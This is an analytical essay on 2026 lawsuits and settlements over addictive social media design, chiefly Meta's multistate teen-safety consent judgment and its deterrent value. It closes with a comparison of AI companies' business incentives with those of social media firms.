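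Meta had warned that it might withdraw its apps from New Mexico if the court imposed the state's demands. Some of the demands may have been hard to meet in one state alone, but the warning was also a bargaining move. New Mexico has about 2 million people, or 0.6% of the US population, so leaving would cost Meta very little revenue. The same threat would be far less believable in California or Texas. An order covering one small state is a weak way to change a product that billions of people use, unless larger states obtain similar orders or Meta decides a single version is simpler.

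A separate New Mexico case against Meta reached a verdict in September. It concerned the company's statements about privacy, so it adds little to the evidence on addictive design.

### Punishing the promise

Texas has also used consumer protection law against TikTok. TikTok had told users that it removed content that broke its rules. According to the state, it left some of that content on the platform and internally labelled it "hard to find" instead of "do not allow". On September 10, 2026, Judge Cory Liu ruled that TikTok had misled users about this filtering and about whether its Restricted Mode shielded children from unsuitable material, according to Reuters' *Texas judge rules TikTok misled users on child safety feature* (2026). *A Texas judge has found TikTok liable for misleading parents* (Stan, 2026) reports that the judge decided TikTok's liability without a jury and found that it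 had misled the public intentionally.

Deception claims appeal to states because they largely avoid Section 230. They concern statements the company made itself, which it can stop making without changing or removing any user's post. When the states sued Meta in federal court, Meta did not ask Judge Gonzalez Rogers to use Section 230 to dismiss the claims that it had made false statements.

The same quality makes such claims a poor tool for changing products. TikTok could comply with a law against deception by removing the "hard to find" videos, or by admitting that it leaves them up. Admitting it would help parents decide whether to allow the app, but would not make the app safer. A company that fears deception suits may also promise less. An order to change the product, like the one in New Mexico, is more important to the question of self-restraint than a larger penalty for misdescribing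 it.

### Settling before the jury decides

School districts have sued the companies over the cost of dealing with students' compulsive use of social media. In 2024 Judge Kuhl dismissed the districts' cases in the California state proceeding, one of the companies' clearest wins. In *Court Dismisses School Districts’ Lawsuits Over Social Media “Addiction”*, Goldman (2024) welcomed the dismissal but thought both California judges had been wrong in 2023 to let the injured users' cases proceed despite Section 230.

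Gonzalez Rogers let the districts' federal claims continue in a narrower form. Her order in the Northern District of California, *MDL 3047 First Order re School District Complaint*, excluded harms that resulted from other people's unforeseeable acts, because those acts broke the chain of causation between the companies and the schools. The first district due for trial was Breathitt County, in rural Kentucky. *Social Media Cos. Must Face School In 1st Addiction MDL Trial* (Atkins, 2026) reports that in February 2026 she refused to rule for the companies before trial on the claim that they had forced the district to spend its limited resources on students' social media problems. Breathitt's case ended in settlements in May, weeks before the June 15 trial date.

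The second Los Angeles trial also ended in settlements. *Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap* (2026) identified the plaintiffs as K.D.B., an 18-year-old woman from Mississippi, and S.J., a 16-year-old girl. S.J. settled with Meta in late October and K.D.B. on October 30, according to CBS News' *Meta settles lawsuit alleging that social media is addictive, averting November trial* (2026). Jury selection had already begun, and Snap was the only defendant left, Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial* noted. On November 2, Snap announced settlements with both plaintiffs, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th-Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*. By then, Meta had also settled with most of the states suing it.

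It is tempting to read a settlement as a confession, but a company that expects to win may still settle. A trial is expensive, executives may have to testify, and a loss would raise the price of thousands of similar cases. Plaintiffs have their own reasons, since they could wait years for an appeal and end up with nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies settle 80% of the cases in which they are at fault and 60% of those in which they are not. Someone who thought the chance of fault was 50% should then revise it, on hearing of a settlement, to:

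(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 57%

A settlement without an admission of fault is weak evidence that the company did wrong. If the sum is public, the settlement is better evidence of what the company was willing to pay to avoid a verdict.

Settlements also delay a ruling on whether infinite scroll is a design choice or a way of publishing, because each one removes a case that could have led to such a ruling. By early November 2026, KGM's was still the only verdict in the Los Angeles cases, so the appeal in her case is the most likely to produce that ruling from a California appeals court.

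## Meta's 2026 settlement with the states

On August 26, 2026, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three US territories, and reached a separate agreement with Texas. Florida and New Mexico were the only states to stay out, and New Mexico had already won an order against the company. Meta agreed to restrict how teenagers use Facebook and Instagram and to pay up to about $18 billion, some of it only if competitors accept similar restrictions. The terms show which changes Meta would accept under pressure, though they don't count as self-restraint because a court order now requires them. The condition about competitors suggests that Meta had not made these changes alone partly because its competitors might not have followed.

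### Why Meta settled in the trial's second week

*Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) sets out the three parts of the federal lawsuit that the states filed in October 2023. The states alleged that Meta had deceived the public about the risks of its platforms, unfairly used features that induce compulsive use in minors, and collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took the case to trial first, in a trial that began on August 18 and could have run through October.

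The two sides had been negotiating for more than two years before they reached the deal, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026). The trial, in which Mark Zuckerberg had yet to testify, made a deal more urgent. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) reported in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that James Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, credited the settlement to the damaging evidence and a bill pending in California.

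Steyer had no inside knowledge of Meta's deliberations, but the sums support this account. The four states were seeking roughly $200 billion, and Meta guaranteed the 47 states and their partners about $12.1 billion. A 6% chance of paying the full $200 billion would have had about the same expected cost (0.06 × $200 billion = $12 billion). The states would probably have won much less than they asked for, and Meta could have appealed for years. Even so, Meta had good reason to settle whether or not it thought it had broken the law.

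Meta admitted no wrongdoing and maintained in the joint motion that its actions were reasonable and lawful. The deal was a consent judgment, an order that the parties write and the court can enforce once a judge approves it. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had to decide whether the terms were fair, reasonable and lawful, but not whether the states' allegations were true. She approved them the same day, according to Mealey's *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (2026). The settlement does not affect the lawsuits by individuals and school districts.

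### What changes for teenagers

The restrictions cover users aged 13 to 17, including those who claim to be adults but whom Meta's software identifies as teenagers.

| Feature | What Meta must provide | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours a day, counted across Facebook and Instagram together | A teenager needs a parent's permission to turn it off |
| Night block | No posting or viewing of feeds, Stories or Reels from midnight to 6 a.m. | It is a default setting |
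| School hours | Most notifications muted from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m., Monday to Friday | A supervising parent can adjust it |
| Like counts | Hidden by default on a teenager's own posts and on other people's | A supervising parent can show them |
| Feed | An optional chronological feed without personalised recommendations | A teenager can choose it, and a parent can require it |
| Autoplay | An option to turn it off | A teenager can choose it, and a parent can require it |

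The apps will also show a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use and when the day's total reaches 60 and 90 minutes. Meta must block filters that imitate cosmetic surgery or extreme make-up. Direct messages are exempt from the daily limit, the night block and the school-hours rule.

Most of the terms last ten years, but Meta (2026) committed to the daily limit and the night block for only five. If YouTube and TikTok join, those two terms will also last ten years, the night block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and the daily limit will become one hour per app. The tighter limit would halve the time allowed for a teenager who uses only Instagram, but it wouldn't affect one who already splits two hours evenly between Instagram and Facebook.

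Meta had previously turned down two of these terms, hiding like counts by default and banning beauty filters. It had since blocked cosmetic surgery filters for teenagers, so only the rule on make-up filters is new. Meta may have found these changes too costly or unpopular to make voluntarily, but it accepted them when the alternative was a verdict.

The daily limit is stronger than TikTok's 60-minute prompt, which teenagers could dismiss themselves, but its effect will depend on how many parents agree to lift it. It also does not affect teenagers who use the apps for less than two hours a day. Teenagers in TikTok's test of its prompt averaged 108.5 minutes a day on that app, so if use of Meta's apps is similar, the limit will mainly affect above-average users.

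### Checking whether the tools work

In 2025, outside testers found most of the safety features on Meta's list broken, missing or ineffective, so a promise of more features would be worth little without inspection. The settlement therefore requires an independent auditor, whom Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general must both approve. The auditor can interview staff and examine internal documents and raw data. If it finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to fix it, but Meta does not have to follow the auditor's other recommendations.

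This is much closer to the nuclear industry's inspections than to the chemical industry's early self-grading, because the inspectors can see inside the company and report to officials who can go back to court. But the audits take place once a year for only five years, while most of the terms last ten. The states also appear to be required to keep the reports confidential, according to Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, which works on platform safety. If so, parents would have no easy way to learn whether the tools protect their children.

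Béjar wanted the settlement to include "effectiveness obligations", which would require measurable reductions in harm. An auditor who confirms that Instagram mutes notifications at 8 a.m. still doesn't know whether anyone is less distressed. Meta did agree to regularly evaluate how often teenagers have potentially harmful experiences, and to share consenting users' data with an independent research foundation. The foundation could eventually produce better evidence on teenagers than the surveys researchers have relied on so far, although people who volunteer their data may differ from those who don't.

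### What the settlement leaves alone

The settlement allows Meta to keep infinite scroll, and personalised recommendations remain the default. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford University, named infinite scroll among the problems the deal does not address. Meetali Jain, who directs the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, objected that the settlement leaves in place default algorithms built to keep children on the platforms.

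Section 230 partly explains this. Gonzalez Rogers had held infinite scroll and engagement-based ranking immune from design claims, which weakened the states' position on both. But she had treated like counts and autoplay the same way, and Meta agreed to change those. A settlement can include terms that the court could not have ordered after a trial. The effect on Meta's business probably mattered too, since an optional chronological feed is likely to reduce the time people spend in its apps much less than a default one would. The 15-minute prompts interrupt an endless feed, but a teenager can dismiss them and continue.

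New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, said the deal omitted protections for children that his state had already won in court (Gioino, 2026, *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*).

Meta also promised the new protections only in the participating states and territories. It could extend them to Florida, or to the rest of the world, at any time. If it does not, that will be strong evidence that the settlement caused the change, just as Snap's limits on advertising to European teenagers pointed to European law as the cause.

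### The guaranteed money and the conditional money

News reports gave different totals for the payment, mostly because some included Texas and others did not. The Kerr County Lead, a Texas news site, reported that Texas has a separate consent judgment and that the money it receives is in addition to the other states' total. Meta's figures cover both agreements.

| | Guaranteed | Depends on rivals | Total |
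|---|---|---|---|
| 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories | $12.1 billion | $5.0 billion | $17.1 billion |
| The same, plus Texas | $12.7 billion | $5.3 billion | $18.0 billion |

The totals differ by $0.9 billion, which, allowing for rounding, roughly matches the sum of just over $1 billion that Texas announced. The split also suggests that part of Texas's money depends on rivals. Texas obtained similar restrictions for teenagers. This was the state's second settlement with Meta worth more than $1 billion, after one over biometric data in 2024 (Klibanoff, 2026).

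Meta will pay in annual instalments over ten years, but it expected to record an expense of about $10 billion immediately. That is less than the $12.7 billion it had guaranteed, probably because money due years from now is worth less than the same sum today. Ten equal payments of $1.27 billion, discounted at 5% a year, are worth about $9.8 billion. For comparison, Meta's annual revenue is $201 billion.

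Meta owes the remaining $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok adopt a one-hour daily limit, a night block and age checks, and each pay the states about $5.3 billion. Half of Meta's conditional payment depends on YouTube's contribution and half on TikTok's. A rival can meet the conduct requirement through a settlement, a law that imposes equivalent duties, or voluntary compliance that someone verifies.

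Accounts disagree about whether Snap is one of these rivals. Bansal and Hendrix include it, while Calvert writes that "core industry members", the agreement's term for Meta's main competitors, refers to Google and TikTok. Meta's breakdown supports Calvert's reading, because it ties half of the money to YouTube and half to TikTok, leaving none that depends on Snap. A matching payment of $5.3 billion would also make little sense for Snap, since it is more than three quarters of the company's annual revenue at its late-2025 rate. The confusion may come from a clause about new competitors, which lists Snap's app as an example of the kind of product it covers.

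### Restraint as a collective action problem

Meta defended the rival clause by arguing that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. If that is true, safety is a collective action problem. Every company would be better off if they all restrained themselves, but each gains by leaving the restraint to others.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies compete for teenagers. Limits on teenage use cost each company that adopts them $1 billion a year in lost advertising. If only one adopts them, it loses another $3 billion as teenagers move to its rival, and the rival gains that $3 billion. If both adopt them, nobody moves, and each company saves $2 billion because parents trust the industry more and fewer people sue. The yearly gain or loss for each, compared with neither acting, is:

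| | Company B adopts limits | Company B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A adopts limits** | A gains $1 billion; B gains $1 billion | A loses $4 billion; B gains $3 billion |
| **Company A carries on** | A gains $3 billion; B loses $4 billion | No change for either |

If B adopts limits, A earns $2 billion more by carrying on without them. If B carries on, A avoids a $4 billion loss by doing the same. A therefore does better without limits whatever B does, and so does B whatever A does. Both carry on and gain nothing, although each could have gained $1 billion if both had adopted limits. This could happen even if their executives care a great deal about children. AI companies racing to release new models could face the same problem.

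The settlement changes the game by binding Meta, which takes the position of A. A rival then gains $3 billion a year by carrying on and $1 billion by joining, so an open letter asking it to join would probably fail. The rival would also have to pay $5.3 billion to join, or about $0.5 billion a year over a decade. It would join only if it expected staying out to cost more than $2.5 billion a year in lawsuits and penalties. Calvert suggests that YouTube and TikTok could spend millions on legal fees if they refuse, but in this example it would take a serious risk of a huge judgment, rather than fees on that scale, to change their minds.

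These conclusions depend heavily on how readily teenagers switch apps. If the viewing that moved were worth $0.5 billion instead of $3 billion, a company whose rival had adopted limits would gain $1 billion by joining and only $0.5 billion by staying out. Each company would then adopt limits if it believed the other would keep its word. Evidence from adults supports Meta's claim that people switch. In the 2020 deactivation experiment by Allcott and colleagues, people who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps. But they gave up Instagram completely for weeks, and a 15-year-old who loses access at midnight might go to sleep instead of opening another app.

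Competition also cannot excuse everything Meta declined to do. When Instagram tested hiding like counts, it lost revenue because people clicked on fewer ads, with no sign that they had left for TikTok. A company that abandons a change like that is protecting its own income, and a promise from its rivals to do the same would not have reduced the loss.

Meta's argument that one company acting alone is not enough weakens the case for relying on voluntary restraint. Kelly Stonelake, a former Meta employee who now campaigns for children's safety online, noted that the industry had long asked people to trust companies to develop their own safeguards. She agreed with Meta's new position but wondered why it had taken a court case for the company to adopt it.

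### Is Meta using the states to bind its competitors?

A less generous reading is that Meta can no longer compete for teenagers without limits, so it wants the states to limit its rivals too. Some critics call the deal "regulatory capture via litigation", meaning that a company has used a lawsuit to turn government power to its own advantage.

The terms offer some support for this view. If YouTube and TikTok both join and pay in full, they pay $10.6 billion between them and Meta pays $5.3 billion more. That extra $15.9 billion gives the states a large financial reason to pursue both companies. If a participating state lets another platform settle comparable claims on easier terms, it must adjust Meta's terms to match, which makes it harder for TikTok to negotiate a cheaper deal.

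Under another clause, the condition that the whole industry has adopted the limits could lapse if a similar new app attracts at least 5 million teenagers who spend at least 30 minutes a day on it for four months. The clause protects Meta from staying under strict rules while teenagers move to a new service, but it also gives the states a reason to restrict that service early. In its announcement, Meta also repeated its call for app stores to check ages, a duty that would fall partly on Google.

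Other terms are less consistent with a plan to hurt competitors. Meta's two-hour limit and night block apply for five years even if no competitor joins, which leaves Meta at a disadvantage in the meantime. If YouTube and TikTok do join, Meta owes more money and accepts tighter limits. The states also had their own reasons for wanting the clause. The Wisconsin Department of Justice described the settlement as a "down payment" towards safer social media across the industry, and Texas and Alabama were already suing TikTok when they settled with Meta.

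The clause looks more like Meta's attempt to avoid being the only restricted company than a trap for rivals, though it could be both. Rules that help Meta compete can still help teenagers. The greater risk is to smaller companies that had no part in the negotiations and may find it much harder to pay for age checks and audits if the terms become the industry standard.

YouTube and TikTok did not rush to accept. On September 4, Calvert still treated their acceptance as an open question. The Texas ruling against TikTok six days later did not concern time limits. In *Attorney General Marshall Announces Historic Settlement with Meta Platforms Inc* (2026), the Alabama Attorney General's Office had announced a September trial date for its own case against TikTok. Snap's November settlements in Los Angeles were with individual plaintiffs, not states. The payoff table would predict this slow start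 for companies that do not yet fear an enormous judgment.

### Speech, privacy and parents

Some critics argue that the settlement imposes restrictions that no legislature could lawfully pass. They have a good case on at least one term. A federal appeals court had already blocked California's attempt to hide like counts from children by default, and the settlement now requires Meta to hide them in most of the country.

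The usual reply to the constitutional objection, that Meta agreed to the terms, is only partly convincing. A company may give up its own right to arrange a page as it likes, and Meta could have hidden the counts or imposed a two-hour limit without asking anyone. But consent means less when the other side is a group of governments seeking $200 billion, and the teenagers whose access shrinks had no say. The objection will become stronger if states threaten similar lawsuits to obtain from YouTube and TikTok what they could not obtain by legislation. Meta's agreement also does not settle the constitutional question. Haley Hinkle of the campaign group Fairplay said that Meta had in effect admitted that law enforcers can regulate platform design, but a company can accept an order to end a lawsuit without conceding that a court would have upheld it.

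Privacy is the most practical worry. Within a year, Meta must be able to distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults to a required level of accuracy, so it must assess everyone's age. Software that predicts age from behaviour spares most people from showing a document, but it makes mistakes. If it mistook 2% of 200 million adults for teenagers, 4 million people would have to prove their age or accept a teenager's account. Stricter software would catch more teenagers posing as adults, but it would also misclassify more adults. The settlement could reduce the loss of privacy by limiting what data Meta may keep and for how long, but some loss is unavoidable if the rules are to apply only to the young.

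Jain's objection that the settlement relies too much on parents applies to only some of its features. The daily time limit, the night block and the hidden like counts all take effect even if parents do nothing. The chronological feed and the autoplay switch work only if someone chooses them, and few families use such tools. Texas Policy Research's *Meta Settlement Raises Texas Parental Rights Questions* asks instead whether the state is taking decisions that belong to parents. Parents can lift the daily limit, so they keep the final decision on the term that affects family life most. If most of them lift it as soon as their children ask, the limit will achieve very little, and the auditor may be one of the few outsiders who know.

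## Whether the penalties are large enough to deter

The argument's fourth premise is that accountability came late and cost the companies less than they had earned from the conduct. Accountability clearly did come late. Meta's researchers told Mark Zuckerberg about problematic use in 2018, and the first jury verdict over addictive design came eight years later. Some of the conduct behind Meta's 2026 settlement with the states goes back more than a decade, and Meta will be paying the settlement until 2035. The claim about cost is harder to check, because outsiders do not know how much the companies earned from the disputed conduct.

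### When a penalty deters

Economists usually treat deterrence as a comparison between a gain and an expected loss, an approach that Gary Becker made famous in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A company that cares only about money does better by restraining itself if:

p × F ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ > G

Here p is the chance that the company will ever have to pay, F is the penalty, and t is the number of years until it pays. The discount rate, r, is the yearly return the company could earn on the money in the meantime. G is the extra profit from carrying on rather than holding back, valued on the day the company decides.

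A penalty equal to the gain from an offense deters only if it is certain and immediate. If only one offender in four pays, the penalty has to be four times the gain. Delay weakens the deterrent further, since at a discount rate of 8% a dollar due in eight years is worth 54 cents today.

### What the settlement costs Meta

PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) calculated that Meta guaranteed $12.19 billion to the 51 jurisdictions listed in the multistate settlement, in ten instalments of $1.166 billion and about $534 million in one-off payments. The first instalment fell due in September 2026, and the others follow each January from 2027. Assuming that Meta pays the one-off sums at the start, the payments were worth about $9.3 billion on the day the settlement took effect, discounted at 8% a year. About $0.46 billion of that settles an older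 privacy dispute, leaving roughly $8.9 billion for harm to young people.

Another $5.0 billion depends on Meta's rivals. Snap, TikTok and YouTube all have to accept similar limits, but only rivals with annual profits above $10 billion have to make matching payments, which may be why accounts disagreed about Snap's role. Tax deductions may reduce the cost of the guaranteed money. The states must identify at least half of it as restitution and remediation, which companies can generally deduct from taxable income, unlike a fine. At the federal rate of 21%, deducting half would save Meta about a tenth of the total.

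The $9.3 billion equals 4.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue and 11% of its operating profit of $83.3 billion, or about six weeks of that profit. Meta recorded most of the cost in a single quarter. A $9.89 billion charge in the third quarter of 2026 reduced its operating profit from what would have been $22.88 billion to $12.99 billion, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026).

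### What Meta gained by carrying on

Many commentators compare the settlement with Meta's total revenue. Rossini (2026), in *Meta’s $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax*, calculates that even the full sum, spread over a decade, is only about 1% of the company's expected revenue. This comparison is useful for judging whether Meta can afford to pay, but not whether it should have behaved differently. Most of Meta's revenue comes from adults and from other countries, and Meta would have kept nearly all of it if it had muted teenagers' notifications at night.

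A penalty that is certain to be imposed only has to exceed the profit a company would lose through restraint, which can be less than 1% of revenue. Judging by Instagram's own tests, hiding like counts by default would have cost it roughly 0.35% of revenue. A company certain of a penalty of 1% of revenue for showing them would have hidden them.

There is no public figure for what the disputed features earned Meta from American teenagers. Wood cites an estimate that six platforms, two of them Meta's, earned nearly $11 billion in advertising revenue from Americans under 18 in 2022. If Meta earned half of that, $5.5 billion a year, and proper limits would have cost it a tenth of its share, it would have gained $0.55 billion a year by going without them. Both fractions are guesses, and the result leaves out what Meta earns from teenagers who stay on as adults, which may be more than it earns from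 advertising to them as teenagers.

The table assumes a penalty worth $9.3 billion when it is imposed. The last column gives the yearly gain a company would need from continuing the conduct to break even after the penalty. If the real gain is larger, the penalty does not deter.

| Chance of paying | Years until the penalty | Value of the penalty when the company decides | Break-even gain per year |
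|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | $0.50 billion | $0.09 billion |
| 50% | 8 | $2.5 billion | $0.44 billion |
| 50% | 4 | $3.4 billion | $1.03 billion |
| 100% | 4 | $6.8 billion | $2.06 billion |

Delay helps the company because it lowers the penalty's present value and allows more years of profit to set against it. Longer misconduct usually brings a larger penalty, which offsets some of this. In 2018, an executive could reasonably have put the chance of paying a penalty at 10% or less, since Section 230 had blocked most lawsuits of this kind. With a gain of $0.55 billion a year, carrying on would have been very profitable at those odds, and still profitable at a 50% chance. But a company that now expects a 50% chance of a similar penalty within four years would do better to hold back.

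A settlement that was far too small to deter Meta in 2018 could be large enough to deter a company today, mainly because a company is now more likely to have to pay and would probably pay sooner. Both changes depend on appeals that are still undecided.

The formula also treats a company as one person who will still be there when the penalty is due. Product teams at the platforms commonly work to targets of six to twelve months, so a penalty eight years away has practically no effect on their decisions. Shareholders pay it, and some of the executives who made the decision will have left by then.

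### The $5 billion privacy penalty

Meta has paid a record fine before. In July 2019, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, announced a $5 billion penalty against the company, then called Facebook, for breaking a 2012 privacy order. The case followed the discovery that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data from tens of millions of Facebook profiles. The penalty was about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue and 23% of its profit, larger shares than the $9.3 billion represents now.

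The new order also required Facebook to create an independent privacy committee on its board, review the privacy risks of new products and submit to regular checks by an outside assessor. Zuckerberg had to certify every quarter that the company was complying, and faced personal penalties if he knowingly certified falsely.

Facebook's shares rose by almost 2% when news of the deal broke. Share prices respond to surprises, and the company had warned investors three months earlier to expect a penalty of $3 billion to $5 billion. The rise therefore shows that investors had feared something worse, perhaps limits on how Facebook could use data. It does not show that $5 billion was too little to influence the company, though critics often cite it as proof that the fine was trivial.

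Facebook's later conduct is a better test, but an imperfect one. In May 2023 the FTC alleged that the company had failed to comply fully with the new order. The agency said the outside assessor had found gaps in the privacy programme, and that Facebook had misled parents about whom their children could talk to on Messenger Kids. Meta called the FTC's action a political stunt. The Messenger Kids allegation covers late 2017 to mid-2019, before the order took effect, so it cannot show that the penalty failed. The assessor's findings are more relevant, but a large company could have gaps in a new privacy programme even if it was trying hard to comply.

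No court has decided whether Meta broke the FTC's order. According to Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), the FTC wanted to bar the company from using minors' data commercially and to restrict new products. Meta challenged the agency's power to reopen the order, and in July 2025 the FTC paused its proceeding to wait for the courts to rule. The delay has weakened the threat of a second penalty.

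There is little sign that the fine made the company more cautious in other areas. Around the time it paid, in April 2020, Instagram delayed its planned launch of hidden like counts, and Meta dropped Project Mercury, its experiment on well-being. A fine for mishandling data may lead a company to handle data better without making it more careful about other harms, such as teenagers losing sleep. Nobody can observe what Facebook would have done without the penalty, so the episode shows only that one very large fine did not obviously change how the company weighed other harms.

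### The same scandal, seven years later

Beyond the $5 billion, Meta paid $725 million to settle a class action brought by users, and in 2026 it agreed to pay $459 million to resolve claims by 46 states and two territories. New Mexico pursued its own case and on October 21, 2026 won $25 billion, the largest penalty Meta has faced.

*Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Jones, 2026) reports that the jury found 26 statements by Meta and its leaders misleading. The jury multiplied those statements by their potential audience in the state, which produced almost 44 million violations. At the legal maximum of $5,000 each, Meta would have owed $219.5 billion, but Judge Francis Mathew reduced the penalty to about $570 per violation. Legal experts told Knauth and Jones that an appeals court may cut it much further because the state did not show that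 particular people saw the statements or relied on them.

Courts rarely award close to the theoretical maximum in such cases. In the states' federal case against Meta, the maximum was $1.4 trillion. The law professor James Grimmelmann told Ortutay (2026) that this was implausible because it would bankrupt the company and leave the states owning it. *States take Meta to trial in California in the biggest fight yet* compares the case with the AI company Anthropic's copyright settlement, in which authors could have claimed $150,000 per book and the company paid about $3,000. An executive who wants a realistic value for F should therefore start with past payments rather than the sums in a complaint.

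New Mexico's case is unusual because Meta could lose money by delaying payment. The $25 billion grows by 15% a year until Meta pays, and an appeal could take three or four years (Hendricks, 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*). If Meta loses after four years, it will owe $40 billion. Discounted at 8% a year, that is worth about $29 billion today, more than the $25 billion Meta could pay now.

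Meta still has good reason to appeal. It had asked the judge for a penalty of no more than $3.45 billion. If a court agreed after four years and added the same interest, the bill would be worth about $4 billion today. Leaving aside legal fees, an appeal is worthwhile if the chance of that result is better than about one in six. Interest also starts only with the judgment, so Meta owes none for the years before it, although some of the statements were already more than ten years old by then.

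### Costs the formula leaves out

F in the formula is a single payment, but losing one case can lead to losing many others. *Meta's $17 billion child-safety settlement is the biggest tech payout ever* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports nearly 2,500 plaintiffs in the California proceeding that produced the first Los Angeles verdict. If each won the $4.2 million that the jury awarded against Meta in that verdict, Meta would owe $10.5 billion. Most will probably get far less, since some have weaker evidence and many will settle. But more than 100,000 people have also demanded arbitration, and paying them even $50,000 each would cost $5 billion.

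In the second quarter of 2026, before the settlement, Meta recorded $2.4 billion in charges for legal proceedings (Meta, 2026). Lawsuits also hurt a company in ways that are hard to value in dollars. They take up executives' time and force them to testify, and the documents that emerge help the next plaintiff. Some people may leave or refuse to join a company they have seen described in court as a danger to children.

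A court-ordered redesign is a weaker deterrent than it looks. Rossini argues that the new limits on teenage use matter more than the money, which is surely right for teenagers, but a company forced to do in 2026 what it should have done in 2018 still keeps eight years of profit. The order adds to the penalty only to the extent that it requires more than the company should have done in the first place, for example by imposing auditors or a time limit the company would never have chosen.

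### Deterrent or cost of business

Those who think liability has begun to deter can point to Meta's share price, which fell 8% in a day after the two verdicts of March 2026. The fall erased over $80 billion of the company's value of more than $1 trillion, while the awards came to about $380 million, which Morningstar's *Meta* described as negligible for a company of Meta's size. Investors were presumably pricing in future cases and limits on the product. Morningstar left its estimate of Meta's long-term value unchanged, so it may have thought the market had overreacted.

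The market was calmer in October. Meta's shares rose 2% after the $25 billion ruling (Schuettler, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, 2026). Later that day they climbed by as much as 7% on quarterly results that included the settlement charge, even as the finance chief, Susan Li, warned of more trials over young users (The Straits Times, *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race*, 2026). Revenue had beaten forecasts, which may explain much of the second rise.

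Others see the penalties as a routine expense. Patton (2026) is titled *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip*, and Nidhi Hegde of the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against corporate power, called even the $25 billion "a drop in the bucket". Meta's capital spending in the third quarter, much of it on AI, was $34.9 billion, three and a half times the settlement charge.

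Such comparisons show only that Meta can pay. Even a rich company has no reason to lose $2 billion to earn $1 billion. A better objection is that Meta owes the guaranteed instalments however it behaves from now on, so they give it no reason to improve, except as a sign of what the next penalty might be. That sign may matter more to YouTube and TikTok, which have not yet settled with most of the states.

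How companies act where no order binds them would help to decide between these views. The settlement does not restrict infinite scroll, which was among the features blamed in the Los Angeles case. If Meta expects to keep losing such cases and finds them expensive, it should change infinite scroll for teenagers before a court makes it do so. If it treats verdicts as a running cost, it will keep the feature and set money aside. Internal launch reviews would be better evidence, because they could show whether anyone rejected a profitable feature over the legal risk. If the companies ran fewer surveys about harm or made vaguer promises to parents, that would suggest they had responded to liability mostly by leaving less evidence.

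## How far AI companies resemble social media companies

The argument's fifth premise is that AI companies resemble social media companies in the ways that matter. A similarity matters for predicting self-restraint if it affects what a company loses by holding back, what it is likely to suffer if it goes ahead, or how soon it learns of a danger. Many of the similarities people mention affect none of these.

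*Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (Appel, 2024) compares chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude with services such as Facebook and X on 21 features. They match on 12, including personalisation and algorithms that outsiders cannot inspect, and differ on nine. These counts are a poor guide to how much restraint AI companies will show, because they give every feature equal weight. For example, they include as a match that the two sides of an exchange can be in different places, which has no bearing on restraint. A feed also supplies posts for as long as someone scrolls, while a chatbot usually gives one answer and waits, and this difference matters a great deal.

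Appel concludes that, for regulation, most of the differences between AI and social media companies are of degree, not kind. That is reasonable for content moderation, Appel's main subject, since both kinds of company have to decide what to allow and face accusations of political bias. But it doesn't follow that they have the same reasons to put safety ahead of revenue.

In early 2024, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier argued in *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI*, published on Schneier on Security, that social media had harmed society through advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopolization, and that AI shared all five attributes. Virality applies least to AI, since a chatbot conversation normally has an audience of one. Lock-in also works differently. Many students stayed on Instagram for fear of missing out, but people who leave ChatGPT don't lose contact with friends.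 They mainly lose what the software has learned about them, and perhaps a chatbot they had come to regard as a friend. If users can leave easily, an AI company has a reason to treat them well, but also a reason to avoid any safeguard that irritates them.

### What another hour of use is worth

Whether an AI company earns more when people stay longer, as social media companies do, depends on how it charges:

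monthly profit per user = subscription fee + hours used × (advertising revenue per hour − computing cost per hour)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an hour of conversation costs a chatbot company 20 cents in computing and brings in 50 cents if the user sees ads. A free user who sees ads and stays for an extra hour earns the company 30 cents. A subscriber who pays a flat $20 a month and sees no ads costs it 20 cents for the same extra hour, so the company has no direct financial reason to prolong that conversation.

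An AI company that sells subscriptions has a financial reason to keep people subscribed. If 5% of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscriber stays for 20 months (1 ÷ 0.05). If emotional attachment lowers the rate to 4%, the average rises to 25 months. At 20 hours of use a month, each extra month is worth $16 after computing costs, so the five extra months are worth $80 per subscriber. Subscriptions therefore remove much of the company's incentive to encourage long sessions, but not its incentive to encourage dependence, which is the greater worry with companion chatbots.

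Business customers weaken the incentives to flatter users and encourage compulsive use. A firm that buys a coding assistant wants working code, and its managers will complain if the tool flatters programmers or wastes their time. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses and developers, so it has less to gain from compulsive use than Meta does.

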